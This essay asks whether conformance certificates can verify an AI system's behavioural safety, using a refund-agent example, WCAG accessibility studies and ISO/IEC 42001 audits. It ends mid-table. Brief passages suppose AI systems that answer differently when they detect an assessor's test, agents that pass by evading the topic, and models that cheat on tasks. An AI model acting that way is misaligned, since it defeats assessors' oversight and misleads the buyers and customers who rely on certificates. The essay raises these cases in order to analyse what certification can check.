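# Can conformance certification verify that an AI system behaves safely?

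## What a certificate says and what a behavioural safety claim needs

A conformance certificate is a written statement by an independent body that a product, process or organisation meets a set of written requirements. Certification bodies now issue such certificates to organisations that build or run AI systems. Those who rely on a certificate, such as a hospital buying software, usually want to know whether the system will behave safely in use, which the requirements may not cover.

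The gap between those two claims depends on the product. A water pipe that held a given pressure in the laboratory will very probably hold it inside a wall, but an AI system that answered 500 test questions well may receive a question unlike any of them in its first week of use.

### How conformity assessment works

The official name for the whole activity is conformity assessment, and its vocabulary comes from two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines it as demonstrating that an object fulfils specified requirements, where a specified requirement is a "need or expectation that is stated". Because the need must be stated, an assessor doesn't have to check one that nobody wrote down, and a product can earn the certificate without meeting it. Meeting the written requirements is called conformance; "conformity" survives mainly in official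 names.

Slides from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reduce the process to four questions: how the product should perform, how anyone knows it performs that way, who says so, and what happens to the assurance next week.

The standard defines how a product should perform. In *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a NIST primer, Carnahan and Phelps (2018) distinguish performance standards from design standards. A performance standard for a water pipe sets the pressure the pipe must withstand and gives a test for it, while a design standard requires copper of a certain gauge and diameter, regardless of how that affects the pipe's performance. They prefer performance standards where possible, and they warn that a standard can be incomplete. A standard that covers a coffee pot's cord but not its heating element can't provide confidence that the pot is electrically safe,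 however strictly the laboratory applies it.

Assessors have three main methods for finding out whether the product performs. Testing determines some characteristic by a set procedure, such as pressurising a pipe and reading the gauge. Inspection means examining a product, design or installation, and it can rest on professional judgement where the requirements are general. In an audit, the assessor gathers records and other information and compares them with the requirements, which makes it the usual method for assessing how an organisation works. None of these yields a certificate until someone reviews the evidence, decides that it is enough, and issues a statement.

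Who issues the statement determines what it is called. A statement from the maker, the first party, is a declaration. A customer or another body with a user's interest is the second party, and may well carry out its own checks before buying. Only a third party, independent of the maker and with no user interest in the product, can issue a certification. ISO/IEC count a consultant whom the maker hires and controls as the first party. Carnahan and Phelps regard the maker's own declaration as generally suitable where the consequences of a failure are low, or where penalties and recalls can deal with bad products afterwards. The UK government counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market in 2024, but according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), third-party firms made up a relatively small part of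 it.

An accreditation body examines a laboratory or certification body and attests that it is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of assessment. *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, describes five levels in this system, from the requirements on the product to the requirements on the accreditation bodies themselves. *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*, a notice from the international weights-and-measures bureau (BIPM), records that a single organisation took over international oversight of accreditation on 1 January 2026. Accreditation concerns the quality of the assessor's work, so it cannot make up for a standard that leaves something out.

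A certificate's scope is the range of objects and characteristics it covers. For an AI system, that should mean the exact system and version, with its tools, settings and permitted uses. Surveillance means repeating checks after the certificate is issued. Carnahan and Phelps report that the US communications regulator requires certification bodies to take samples of certified radio transmitters from suppliers or the marketplace, test them again and report the results each year. If the product no longer meets the requirements, the issuer can suspend or withdraw the certificate. ISO/IEC note that even a valid certificate is not in itself a legal guarantee.

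### Certificates for organisations and certificates for products

Accreditation bodies recognise certification of persons, products and management systems, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that a certification scheme has to fit one of these three kinds. Certificates for persons matter little here. The other two are easy to confuse because a company can display either one next to its product on its website.

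A product certificate concerns one identified product in a stated configuration. A management-system certificate concerns how an organisation runs its processes, including who is responsible for what, how staff record and correct faults, and whether management reviews the results. The best-known management-system standard is ISO 9001, for quality management. According to *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, a joint statement by ISO and IAF, then the international association of accreditation bodies, customers can expect a certified organisation to consistently supply products that meet their requirements and the law's. But the statement also warns that the standard sets requirements for the management system, not for the products, and that a certificate does not imply that the product itself has been certified. On food safety management, IAF and ISO say that certification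 to ISO 22000 does not mean that a company will never have to recall its food. The AI counterpart, ISO/IEC 42001, works the same way, and *CEDAR-42001* (2026) observes that it does not certify the safety of a deployed system.

There is a good argument for certifying a maker's management system when the product is software. Under Europe's former medical-device rules, the designated assessment bodies expected makers of software devices to submit their full quality system for assessment, even where the law also offered routes based on checking the product. *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* explains that nobody can test software exhaustively, so assurance had to come from how the maker developed the software and monitored it after sale. A careful process makes dangerous faults less likely and speeds up their repair. But a buyer who knows only that the process was careful still doesn't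 know which dangers the maker looked for in this system or what the maker found, and that is most of what the buyer needs to know to assess a claim about behaviour.

### Behavioural safety properties and the refund agent

A behavioural safety property is a claim about what an AI system does, or never does, across the situations it meets in use. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a lending agent (an AI system that takes actions through other software) that never approves a loan exceeding the applicant's debt-to-income threshold. The paper contrasts such properties with the ones researchers have mostly tried to prove about neural networks, which concern the robustness of a single network. A language model that is harmless when it drafts emails may be dangerous when it can move money, so a certificate for the model alone would not show that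 the lending agent stays within the loan threshold.

Such "never" claims are hard to support because one bad loan would refute them, and some cases remain untested however many good loans the system makes. Some researchers therefore try to establish an upper bound on the probability of unsafe behaviour, for which tests can provide at least some evidence. Others doubt that behavioural tests are enough. The position paper *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) argues that in high-consequence cases verifiers also need to study the model's internal workings, but acknowledges that the methods for doing so are not yet sufficient either.

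Suppose an online shop runs an AI customer-service agent that answers questions, looks up orders and issues refunds. The shop wants the agent never to pay out more than a set limit, say £200 on any order, and never to mislead a customer about their rights.

The refund limit is almost trivial to write down. Someone has to settle whether store credit counts, and whether two refunds of £150 on the same order break the rule (they should). After that, any two assessors who read the payment log will reach the same verdict. The shop does not have to rely on the AI model to follow the limit, because the payment software can refuse any refund that would take an order's total refunds above £200. The assessor can then focus on whether that check works and whether the agent has some way around it.

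Now suppose a customer's kettle stops working 40 days after purchase, and the law where the customer lives gives buyers a remedy for faulty goods for two years. The agent replies that the shop accepts returns within 30 days and that this period is over. That may be an accurate statement of the shop's policy, but it leaves the customer with the false belief that they have no remedy.

As the kettle example shows, anyone who tries to turn "never misleads" into a requirement must decide whether an omission counts, and whether the rule concerns the agent's wording or the customer's resulting belief. If it concerns belief, they must also decide which customer to consider, since a lawyer and someone reading in their third language may understand the same reply differently. They must then decide which country's law applies and what the agent should tell people where courts disagree. A list of forbidden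 phrases would not be enough, because the kettle reply contains nothing that one could sensibly forbid.

Testing is no easier. The payment log doesn't record whether customers were misled, so someone with legal knowledge has to read the conversations or ask people afterwards what they understood. Customers can put the same question in thousands of ways, and the agent may answer the same wording differently on two occasions. An agent could also pass by declining to discuss rights at all, since it would then rarely mislead anyone, but it wouldn't help the kettle's owner.

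A scheme owner who needs requirements that assessors can check by next spring will be tempted to substitute an easier requirement, perhaps that the agent must always show a link to the returns policy. Assessors can verify that in an afternoon, but the presence of a link doesn't establish that the agent behaves safely.

### Why web accessibility is a useful comparison

Websites offer an older case of the same problem. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) develops the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the main written standard for making web pages usable by people with disabilities. According to W3C's *WCAG 2 Overview*, the current version, 2.2, has 13 guidelines under four principles, and each guideline has testable success criteria that a page either meets or fails. Each criterion has a level, and a page conforms at level A, the minimum, if it meets all the level A criteria. Level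 AA requires all the A and AA criteria, and level AAA requires all three sets. Under W3C's *Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 2.1* (2025), for example, an image must have a text alternative that serves the same purpose (level A), and ordinary text must have a contrast ratio with its background of at least 4.5:1 (AA) or 7:1 (AAA). Conformance applies to whole pages, and if several pages make up one process, such as a checkout, all of them must conform.

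Those two examples resemble the refund agent's two properties. A program can measure contrast, much as it can add up refunds, but text alternatives require judgement. W3C's *Challenges with Accessibility Guidelines Conformance and Testing, and Approaches for Mitigating Them* (2020) describes an image whose text alternative reads "red, white, and blue bird". An automated checker passes the image because it has a text alternative, while a person sees that the image is the American Airlines logo and that a blind traveller needs to hear the airline's name.

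WCAG is a useful comparison mainly because it is old. Version 2.0 dates from December 2008, so researchers have had time to compare the results of WCAG checks with what disabled people could do on the same websites. AI standards are too new to have much evidence of that sort. W3C itself warns that even content at level AAA will not be accessible to people with every type, degree or combination of disability.

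The comparison's largest weakness is that a web page does not adapt to its tester. Big sites do vary what they show by location, device and user, which already makes them hard to check, but an ordinary page has no way of treating an accessibility assessor differently from anyone else. An AI system's output depends on the messages it receives, so if an assessor's messages look like a test, the replies may differ from those a customer would get. If anything, the accessibility evidence probably makes AI certification look more reliable than it is. Where a checklist misses problems on pages that don't adapt to the tester, there is little reason to expect it to do better on a system that can.

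WCAG is also a poor guide to certification bodies, because a site owner can claim conformance without involving one. W3C's *Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 2 Level AAA Conformance* carries a notice that W3C does not verify the claims. Accessibility research can help explain the checklist and the people who apply it, but evidence about the effects of independent certificates has to come from other industries.

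### Five questions to ask of a certificate

The gap between a certificate and a behavioural safety claim can open in several places. Five questions locate it.

1. **Do the requirements cover the harms?** Coverage is the share of the harms or problems met in use that some written requirement addresses. A standard with a refund limit and nothing on customers' rights has poor coverage for a shop whose customers mostly complain about bad advice.

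2. **Would assessors agree?** Assessor agreement is how often qualified assessors reach the same verdict on the same requirement and the same product. If two competent people split over the kettle conversation, the shop's certificate depends partly on which of them it happened to get.

3. **Do the tests represent use?** Assessors may agree perfectly about 200 polite, well-spelled questions. Real customers are angry or confused, some write in two languages at once, and a few are trying to extract money.

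4. **Does the result still hold later?** The shop may switch to a newer model in March, or give the agent a tool for issuing vouchers. Either change can take the system outside the certificate's scope, and without surveillance nobody need notice.

5. **Do certified products cause less harm?** An outcome study compares the harm caused by certified and uncertified products or firms, or by products with high and low scores. Such a comparison needs care, because careful firms may be the ones that apply for certificates in the first place.

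The order of the first four questions matters, since agreement among assessors is of little use if they agree about the wrong requirements. The question about harm is somewhat separate, because if good studies showed that certified agents misled far fewer customers, a buyer could rely on the certificate without knowing exactly why it worked. But that evidence is available only after customers have used the products for a while, and by then the shop may be running a different agent.

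## What happened when disabled people used websites checked against WCAG

The largest early comparison between WCAG checks and disabled people's own experience came from an official investigation in Great Britain. The Disability Rights Commission's *The Web* (2004) reports that researchers at City University, London, checked websites against WCAG 1.0, then the current version, and also asked disabled people to use them. W3C had ranked WCAG 1.0's 65 checkpoints, the forerunners of today's success criteria, in three priorities, which corresponded to levels A, AA and AAA.

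### The 2004 investigation

Software tested the home pages of 1,000 sites and found violations of Priority 1 checkpoints on 808 of them. The other 192 did not necessarily conform at level A, because some checkpoints require human judgement and the software could only issue warnings about those. Six home pages passed the automatic checks for level AA, but only two of them conformed when people examined them by hand. None of the 1,000 reached level AAA. The average page violated checkpoints in about 108 places, though not every violation would trouble every user.

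Fifty disabled people then tried 100 of the sites. Some were blind or partially sighted, and others were dyslexic, deaf or hard of hearing, or had a physical impairment that affected their use of a computer. The researchers gave each person ten sites and two tasks per site. The panel attempted 913 tasks, mostly at home on their own equipment. People at home couldn't always tell whether they had succeeded, so the success rates use only the 769 tasks where the outcome was reasonably certain. The panel completed 76% of these. Blind participants completed 53%, while the other groups completed between 76% and 85%.

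The panel and the experts working with them recorded 585 problems. For 45% of these, the researchers could find no checkpoint that the site had violated, so the same problems could have occurred on a site that conformed at any level. Eight of the 65 checkpoints accounted for 82% of the remaining problems. These eight covered matters such as text equivalents for images, colour contrast, unclear links and unexpected pop-up windows. Five of them, which accounted for 34% of all the problems, were not classed as Priority 1. Together with the 45% for which no violation was found, this means that about four in five of the problems could have occurred on a site that conformed at level A.

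Software did much worse than the full set of checkpoints. The researchers ran it on up to 500 pages of each of the 100 sites, nearly 39,000 pages in total, and compared the output with the panel's results. They concluded that automated tests alone do not predict disabled people's experience, though they reported this null result only for the number of warnings and gave no separate figure for definite violations. A closer inspection of 20 sites helps to explain why. Of the problems that a checkpoint covered, 69% could be found only by following up the software's warnings by hand, and 95% of the warnings that the inspectors followed up revealed no violation. On those figures, software alone would have found only about 17% of the problems that users had.

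A smaller part of the investigation was more favourable to accessible design. The researchers compared blind panel members with a matched group of non-disabled people on three sites with high accessibility ratings and three with low ones.

| | Non-disabled users | Blind users |
|---|---|---|
| High-rated sites: tasks completed | nearly all | nearly all |
| High-rated sites: mean time per task | 36 seconds | 114 seconds |
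| Low-rated sites: tasks completed | all | 67% |
| Low-rated sites: mean time per task | 52 seconds | 173 seconds |

Poor design slowed both groups, who took about 50% longer on the low-rated sites, but it stopped only the blind users from finishing tasks. Even on the high-rated sites, blind users took about three times as long as the other group and rated 18% of their tasks as taking unacceptably long. The sample was only six sites, and a highly rated site did not necessarily conform to WCAG. Still, this is some of the best evidence that accessible design, as rated by experts, makes a practical difference.

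### What counts as covered

W3C (2004) replied on the day the report came out, arguing that its guidelines covered 95% of the barriers, with WCAG covering 77% and a separate W3C standard for browsers and media players covering another 18%. This argument has some merit. Blind people commonly use a screen reader, software that reads a page aloud or sends it to a Braille display, and some of the recorded problems arose because the screen reader could not detect links on the page. A site owner can't always fix that. But the blind user faces the barrier regardless of which standard should have dealt with it, and a certificate against one standard gives no assurance about the other.

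The 95% and the 55% are not directly comparable either. W3C looked only at the most frequent problems, which the Commission had listed by type of impairment and which add up to 425 of the 585. More than half of the 425 concern confusing navigation or unclear and cluttered layouts. W3C must have treated most of those as covered to reach 95%, whereas the City University researchers thought WCAG dealt inadequately with navigation and asked for new recommendations on it.

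So the two sides probably meant different things by "covered". A page can be confusing to navigate without breaking a standard's rule about navigation. Someone relying on a certificate needs "covered" to mean that the problem breaks a rule, because an assessor who finds no violation will pass the page.

W3C's other, stronger objection was that so few sites in the investigation conformed to WCAG that it was hard to draw clear conclusions about how conformance affects users. W3C added that the comparison of high-rated and low-rated sites, if anything, supported its guidelines.

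A Norwegian study found lower coverage than the British one. Rømen and Svanæs (2012), in *Validating WCAG versions 1.0 and 2.0 through usability testing with disabled users*, observed seven disabled people and six non-disabled people using two websites. They judged that someone applying WCAG 1.0 could have identified only 27% of the accessibility problems, and that WCAG 2.0 would have added about five percentage points. Because they had observed only seven disabled people, they also calculated upper limits for these figures, which were 42% for WCAG 1.0 and 49% for WCAG 2.0 at 95% confidence.

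Some of the problems that WCAG missed were serious. *Disabled people and the Web* (Freire, 2012), a doctoral thesis that reviews this research, reports that the Norwegian study classed six problems as critical, meaning that they prevented a user from completing a task. Only one of the six corresponded to a Priority 1 checkpoint in WCAG 1.0, and only two to a level A criterion in WCAG 2.0. Both websites belonged to municipalities and were very similar, so the exact percentages may not apply to other kinds of site.

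### Whether conforming sites had fewer problems

Answering W3C's objection required testing sites that conformed. *Guidelines are Only Half of the Story*, a 2012 paper by Power, Freire and colleagues, reported an attempt to do this. They began with 72 sites that still existed from the British investigation, found that very few conformed to either version of WCAG, and then searched widely for better ones. Their final sample of 16 sites still included only one that conformed to WCAG 2.0 at level AA and one at level AAA.

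They recruited 32 blind people, and ten of them tried each site. The participants carried out two or three tasks per site, such as finding information on council tax or booking concert tickets, and said aloud what they were thinking. Whenever they ran into a problem, they rated its severity on a four-point scale from cosmetic to catastrophic, where a catastrophic problem was one that stopped them from continuing. They encountered 1,383 problems in total. The counts for nine of the sites show how loosely these followed conformance:

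| Site | WCAG 2.0 level | Criteria violated | Problems | Catastrophic problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lflegal.com | AAA | 0 | 51 | 6 |
| green-beast.com | AA | 3 | 49 | 2 |
| Copac | A | 2 | 57 | 6 |
| Department of Health | A | 6 | 94 | 14 |
| Pret | none | 21 | 54 | 3 |
| Digizen | none | 12 | 54 | 31 |
| British Museum | none | 8 | 156 | 23 |
| Ford | none | 33 | 169 | 49 |
| Ticketmaster | none | 35 | 198 | 28 |

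The AAA site violated no criteria, yet its ten users had about five problems each, and six of the problems were catastrophic. Pret's site violated 21 criteria, and its users fared about as well. But the two sites with the most violations, Ford and Ticketmaster, also had the most problems.

After excluding Ticketmaster as an outlier, Power and colleagues found a moderate correlation (r = 0.54) across the whole sample between the number of criteria a site violated and the number of problems per user. This accounts for a little under a third of the variation between sites in problems per user. The number of times a site broke the same criterion did not correlate significantly with users' problems. Freire also tested the same 16 sites with 19 partially sighted and 13 dyslexic people, and found no significant correlation between the number of criteria violated and users' problems for either group.

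Power and colleagues found no significant difference in the number of problems between sites that conformed to WCAG 2.0 and sites that didn't. However, only four of the sixteen sites fully conformed at any level, so the test was too weak to show that conformance makes no difference. Those four had 63 problems on average, a third fewer than the average of 94 for the other twelve, but with so few sites the difference could easily be chance.

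The researchers enlarged the conforming group by adding three sites that had narrowly missed level A, but the thesis and the paper differ on which three. The thesis lists the sites of York council, the Automobile Association and an NHS body. With those three, conforming sites average 67 problems and the others 102. The difference is not significant, which matches the published result. The paper lists Digizen, JISC and Royal Mail. With those three, the averages would be 59 and 108, and the same test would give a significant difference (p ≈ 0.03). Because the result depends on which three sites are added, it can't settle whether conformance helps.

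The same data show a clearer difference for the older guidelines, WCAG 1.0. The four sites that failed them had 151 problems on average, significantly more than the conforming sites. Sites at level A and sites at level AA both averaged about 65, so level AA apparently brought no benefit over level A. Other evidence also suggests that the levels don't reflect what matters most to users. In a small study by Harrison and Petrie (2007), which Freire reviews, all six accessibility problems that users rated as catastrophic corresponded to Priority 2 or Priority 3 checkpoints.

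All of these comparisons are between different websites, so differences other than conformance could explain the results. A site that only publishes articles is probably easier to make conformant than one that sells concert tickets, and it is also easier to use, so conformant sites could be easier to use even if conformance did nothing. Leuthold and colleagues (2008) avoided this problem by having 39 blind people test three versions of one website. As Freire reports, the original followed no guidelines, another version complied with WCAG 1.0, and a text version followed guidelines that the researchers had written for blind users. People were not significantly faster or more satisfied with the WCAG version than with the original, nor did they make significantly fewer errors. The text version did bring significant improvements in search tasks. The study covered only one website, but it is the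 closest of these studies to a proper experiment on conformance.

In *The future of WCAG* (2013), the accessibility consultancy Hassell Inclusion complains that a site that misses a single level A criterion gets the same verdict as one whose makers have never heard of WCAG. It proposes scoring sites by how many criteria they meet, with separate scores for different groups of disabled people. A buyer would similarly learn more from a certificate that listed the unmet requirements than from a bare pass or fail.

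### Three reasons why problems remain

Coverage figures combine problems with quite different causes. Power and colleagues checked whether WCAG 2.0 had a criterion directly relevant to each problem, and then whether the page met it. There are three possible results: no criterion covers the problem, a criterion covers it but the page didn't meet it, or the page met the criterion and the user had the problem anyway. Freire's thesis gives the figures for all three groups of users, who had 3,012 problems between them.

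| Users | No rule covers the problem | Rule not followed | Rule followed but didn't help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 49.5% | 42.1% | 8.4% |
| Partially sighted | 65.7% | 20.9% | 13.4% |
| Dyslexic | 83.8% | 12.7% | 3.5% |

The paper gives nearly the same coverage for blind users, 50.4%. These percentages depend on which criteria the researchers judged directly relevant to each problem. The researchers didn't count criteria that were relevant only on a generous reading.

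Many of the problems that no rule covered involved finding information. About 14% of blind users' problems arose because information was missing from a page where they expected it, or appeared on a page where they didn't. On the Department of Health's site, for example, people had to find the name of the minister in charge of public health. The links included "Public Health", "About us" and "Contact", and the name was under "About us". WCAG 2.0 requires that users can work out the purpose of each link, but Freire points out that describing each link better would not necessarily have solved the problem, which lay in how the site was organised.

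WCAG 2.0 covered a smaller share of dyslexic users' problems than of any other group's. Hassell Inclusion notes that people with cognitive, learning and literacy difficulties were under-represented when the standard was created, which may well be part of the explanation. A single coverage figure for a standard can be misleading, because WCAG 2.0 covered half of one group's problems and a sixth of another's.

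Certification should be able to help where a site did not follow a relevant rule, since the assessor's job is to find violations. Based on the table, if assessors had found every violation on these sites and the owners had successfully fixed them all, blind users would have had about 42% fewer problems and dyslexic users about 13% fewer. These figures are rough upper limits, because some fixes would not have worked.

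When a site followed the rule and users had the problem anyway, the rule itself needs to change. These cases made up 16.7% of the problems that WCAG 2.0 covered, or 8.4% of all blind users' problems. (The paper's abstract calls the 16.7% a share of websites, but the results section shows that it is a share of covered problems.) Blind users had 117 problems with links whose destination was unclear to them, and in 41 of these the link met the criterion on link purpose. Another 16 problems arose on pages that met the level A criterion for video by describing in text what happens, because the users wanted a spoken description alongside the soundtrack.

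However, the 8.4% figure doesn't measure how often the rules fail, because it counts only problems that people reported. To find out how often a rule fails, researchers would also have to count the times a site followed it and nothing went wrong, such as when an image's text alternative worked well. Some individual rules do help. Freire cites an experiment by Watanabe (2007) in which properly coded headings reduced how much longer blind people took than sighted people on some tasks, though only four blind people took part.

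The refund agent could go wrong in the same three ways. Its standard may not mention customers' legal rights. The agent may sometimes break a rule that requires it to mention those rights when a product is faulty. Or it may always show the required link to the returns policy, but the kettle's owner still concludes that they have no remedy. A stricter assessor would help only with the broken rule. The gap in the standard needs a new requirement, and someone has to test the link with real customers to discover that it doesn't work.

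### Accessibility problems or usability problems

People disagree about whether the problems that WCAG doesn't cover count against it. W3C argued in its reply that accessibility guidelines address barriers specific to people with disabilities, while usability affects everyone. Sighted people might also look for the minister's name in the wrong place. On this view, about half of what the British panel reported was outside what WCAG was meant to address.

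Hassell Inclusion agrees with W3C that adding every usability problem to WCAG may not be the answer. It thinks addressing all the problems disabled people have may be impossible, because their disabilities and their experience of the web vary so much. The essay also quotes Detlev Fischer, who argues that good usability depends much more on context and is harder to define, so a longer set of guidelines would be harder to impose and to check.

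Power and colleagues reject the distinction between accessibility and usability problems for three reasons. Accessibility means that people with disabilities can use the web, which requires dealing with everything that gets in their way. Problems that blind and sighted people share can be worse for blind people. And WCAG 2.0 already includes usability rules, such as those on helping users notice and correct errors.

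Their claim about severity comes from a study by Petrie and Kheir (2007), in which six blind and six sighted people used the websites of two mobile phone companies. According to Freire's account of the study, 66% of the problems on one site affected only blind participants and 17% affected both groups. On the other site, the figures were 58% and 11%. If that is typical, sighted people don't have most of the problems that blind people have. But with only six people in each group, the sighted participants may have missed some of the shared problems by chance. Power and colleagues had no sighted participants, so we can't tell from their data how many of the 1,383 problems were specific to blind people.

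Which side is right depends on what the certificate is for. A regulator enforcing a law against discrimination has good reason to ask whether disabled people are worse off than others. A blind person who wants a train ticket needs to know whether they can buy it, however any obstacle is classified. A standard can reasonably leave out usability as long as nobody presents the certificate as evidence that disabled people can use the site. Similarly, an AI scheme can treat the kettle reply as poor customer service rather than a safety problem, but then its certificate is no evidence that the agent doesn't mislead people.

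### Newer versions of WCAG and today's websites

These user studies are all older than WCAG 2.1 and 2.2. Comparable studies of the newer versions are hard to find, so it isn't clear how far coverage has improved. WCAG 2.1 closed at least one gap by adding a contrast criterion for controls and graphics. The contrast criteria in WCAG 2.0 applied only to text, so Freire counted a faint icon on a button as a problem the guidelines didn't cover.

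Most of the recent data are about how often sites fail to follow WCAG. WebAIM, an accessibility organisation, uses software to test the home pages of the top million websites every year. WebAIM (2025) found WCAG failures on 94.8% of them. The share of pages with failures hardly changed in seven years, from 97.8% in 2019 to 95.9% in 2026, in the series that Ott (2026) compiled from the annual reports. The average number of errors per page rose from 51 in 2025 to 56.1 in 2026, according to WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* (2026).

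Most of these errors are basic. In 2025, six types accounted for 96% of the errors the software detected. The most common were low-contrast text, on 79% of home pages, and missing text alternatives for images, on 56%. WebAIM warns that a page without detected errors isn't necessarily accessible or conformant, so fully conformant pages must be rarer than pages without detected errors.

In a doctoral thesis based partly on observing 13 professional developers at work, Swallow found that a lack of practical guidance hindered them more than a lack of awareness of accessibility or concern about it. Interviews with another 26 developers suggested that they put technical conformance ahead of users' experience. If so, stricter enforcement of WCAG might well lead developers to conform more closely without paying much attention to whether their sites work for disabled people.

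Surveys of users confirm that barriers remain common, but they can't show whether conformance reduces them. Of the 193 respondents in the American Foundation for the Blind's *Access Barriers in Websites and Mobile Apps* who had applied for jobs on websites, only 10% reported no barriers, and 37% met barriers frequently. Respondents were unlikely to know whether an employer's site conformed to WCAG, so their answers don't distinguish sites that had passed an audit from sites that nobody had checked.

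### How often audits pass unusable sites

Audits may often pass websites that disabled people can't use, but the coverage figures don't measure how often this happens. Researchers calculate coverage by starting with the problems that users had. To find out how often audits pass unusable sites, they would have to start with sites that passed and count how many are unusable.

The share of problems a standard covers can differ widely from the share of passing sites that are usable. If a standard covers only half of all problems, and the rest are mostly minor irritations, few passing sites will be unusable. Many unusable sites could still pass a standard that covers 95% of problems if the missing 5% included checkouts that blind customers can't find.

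Coverage also depends on which sites the researchers tested. Suppose a site has 100 problems and WCAG covers 50 of them. If the owner fixes those 50, WCAG covers none of the rest, so measured coverage falls from 50% to zero even though the site has half as many problems. The published figures come mostly from sites that didn't conform to WCAG, and measured coverage would probably be lower on sites that did.

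A direct study would take a reasonable number of sites that had passed a full audit, ask disabled people to do the most important tasks on each, and count the sites on which they failed. None of the studies here did this on a useful scale, mainly because researchers could find so few conforming sites. The limited evidence is mixed. On the three high-rated sites in the British investigation, blind users completed nearly all their tasks. On the AAA site that Power and colleagues tested, ten people attempted two or three tasks each and met six problems that stopped them. Hassell Inclusion's essay mentions unpublished BBC research in which audits were poor at predicting the problems users had, but that research also concerns individual problems, not whole sites that passed.

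The evidence does support the narrower conclusion that disabled people will probably still have problems using a site that passes a full WCAG audit, many of them of kinds that no criterion covers. A pass from software alone is much weaker evidence that a site is accessible. Four of the six home pages that passed the automatic checks for level AA in 2004 failed when people checked them by hand.

User testing also has limits. W3C's draft guide *Involving Users in Web Accessibility Evaluation* cautions that even large studies can't cover the full diversity of disabilities, people and situations, and recommends combining user tests with WCAG checks. Despite its findings, the Disability Rights Commission also supported combining certification with user involvement. It recommended a kite mark for website owners who had followed best-practice guidance, which was to require them to involve disabled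 people from the initial design to the final tests.

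## What today's AI certificates examine

A WCAG audit can miss problems, but it does examine pages that people will use. Assessors can issue one of the best-known kinds of AI certificate without examining any AI system. Anyone who relies on a certificate therefore needs to know what the assessor examined, which text they compared it with, what method they used, and how long the result is meant to hold.

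Suppose the company that supplies the refund agent advertises itself as "ISO/IEC 42001 certified". The certificate covers how the supplier works, so it would be the same if the supplier had sold the shop a different agent.

### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023 as a standard for AI management systems. Its requirements cover the organisation's context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. An annex lists controls, and each organisation records in a Statement of Applicability which ones it has adopted.

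The auditor works mainly from documents, records and interviews. At the refund agent's supplier, they might ask for the agent's risk assessment, find out who approved it, and check whether staff followed the company's own procedure after a complaint. They don't have to send the agent any messages. Certificates normally last three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year that also examines the management system.

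BSI (2026), the British standards body, compared ISO/IEC 42001 with the EU AI Act's requirements for a provider's quality management system. The Act requires design checks and testing for each AI system, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for the process and includes controls that the organisation can select. The Act also requires monitoring of systems after sale, and the closest match BSI found in ISO/IEC 42001 is an evaluation of the organisation's own performance. BSI found no counterpart to the duty to report serious incidents to the authorities. BSI sells standards and certification, so it has an interest in showing that companies need another standard, but most of these differences are to be expected in a standard about organisations.

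Organisations select their own controls, so two companies with the same certificate may have adopted different ones. A buyer should ask for the Statement of Applicability and for the certificate's exact scope, which may leave out the product they are buying.

*CEDAR-42001* shows in more detail what such an audit covers. It breaks the standard down into 159 audit questions and applies them to the records of Meridian Robotics, a fictional company that builds and operates mobile robots. Meridian has good conventional engineering, including an independent emergency stop and tested stopping distances, but weak control of its AI. Nobody at the company monitors how the AI models perform in service. Meridian has not fully checked a perception model it bought from a supplier, and it has left the network that carries stop commands to the robots outside the scope of its management system.

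Meridian conformed on 143 of the 159 questions. It would not have received a certificate yet, because seven of the remaining findings were major nonconformities, which a company must correct before it can be certified. The researchers assigned 127 of the questions to general governance and only 32 to a particular part of the system, such as sensing, control or human supervision.

The researchers also scored how well Meridian monitored each practice, improved it and connected it with the rest of the system. Only 49 of the 143 conforming answers (34%) reached their "high assurance" category. They chose the threshold for that category, and the share ranged from 22% to 46% when they tried four alternatives. Meridian is fictional, so these figures are not estimates for real companies, but the example shows how an auditor can correctly record that a practice conforms when there is little evidence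 that anyone measures whether it works.

### The Cruise accident

The same researchers applied their questions to an accident in San Francisco in October 2023, when another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi stopped, but then pulled over, as programmed, while the pedestrian was still underneath it. Its software had not kept an adequate record of where the pedestrian was, and remote staff could not intervene before it finished pulling over. Investigators later criticised how Cruise had reported the accident.

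The researchers could answer 51 of the 159 questions from the public record and left the other 108 unassessed. They found nonconformities on 50 of the 51. Accident reports mostly describe what went wrong, so they contain little about routine practices that may have been satisfactory. The researchers used Cruise only as an example for analysis, so their findings don't mean that Cruise failed an ISO/IEC 42001 audit or that a certified company caused the accident.

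They also knew the outcome, which an auditor visiting Cruise a month before the accident would not have known. That auditor could have checked whether the company had a procedure for assessing the risks of its driving software, and whether engineers had followed it. But pulling over after a collision is often sensible, and a general standard for AI management doesn't require a car to check first that nobody is beneath it. An auditor who knew enough about vehicles might still have noticed the omission, but a test with a dummy under the car would have been a much more direct way to find the fault.

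Even with a full list of nonconformities, a buyer might not have known which ones were dangerous. *CEDAR-42001* rates two of its findings on Cruise as equally severe, although one concerns communication and disclosure and the other concerns the decision to move the car.

A management-system certificate can cover an organisation's work on many AI models. Two models from the same developer could therefore fall under the same certificate even if one cheats on one task in twenty and the other on half of its tasks. That certificate would also not help a buyer choose between them.

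### The EU's procedures for high-risk systems

The AI Act requires a conformity assessment only for systems it classes as high-risk. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026), Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues determine which procedure applies to which system. They work for Germany's national accreditation body but write in their own names.

A system can be high-risk because it is used in an area such as biometrics, education, employment or law enforcement, unless its role there is minor. It can also be high-risk as a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, or as the product itself, but only if the law on that product requires an outside body to assess it. The refund agent almost certainly meets neither description, so the shop could start using it without any conformity assessment under the Act.

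| High-risk system | Procedure | Outside assessor | Outside checks afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education, employment and most other listed uses | Internal control | No | None within the procedure |
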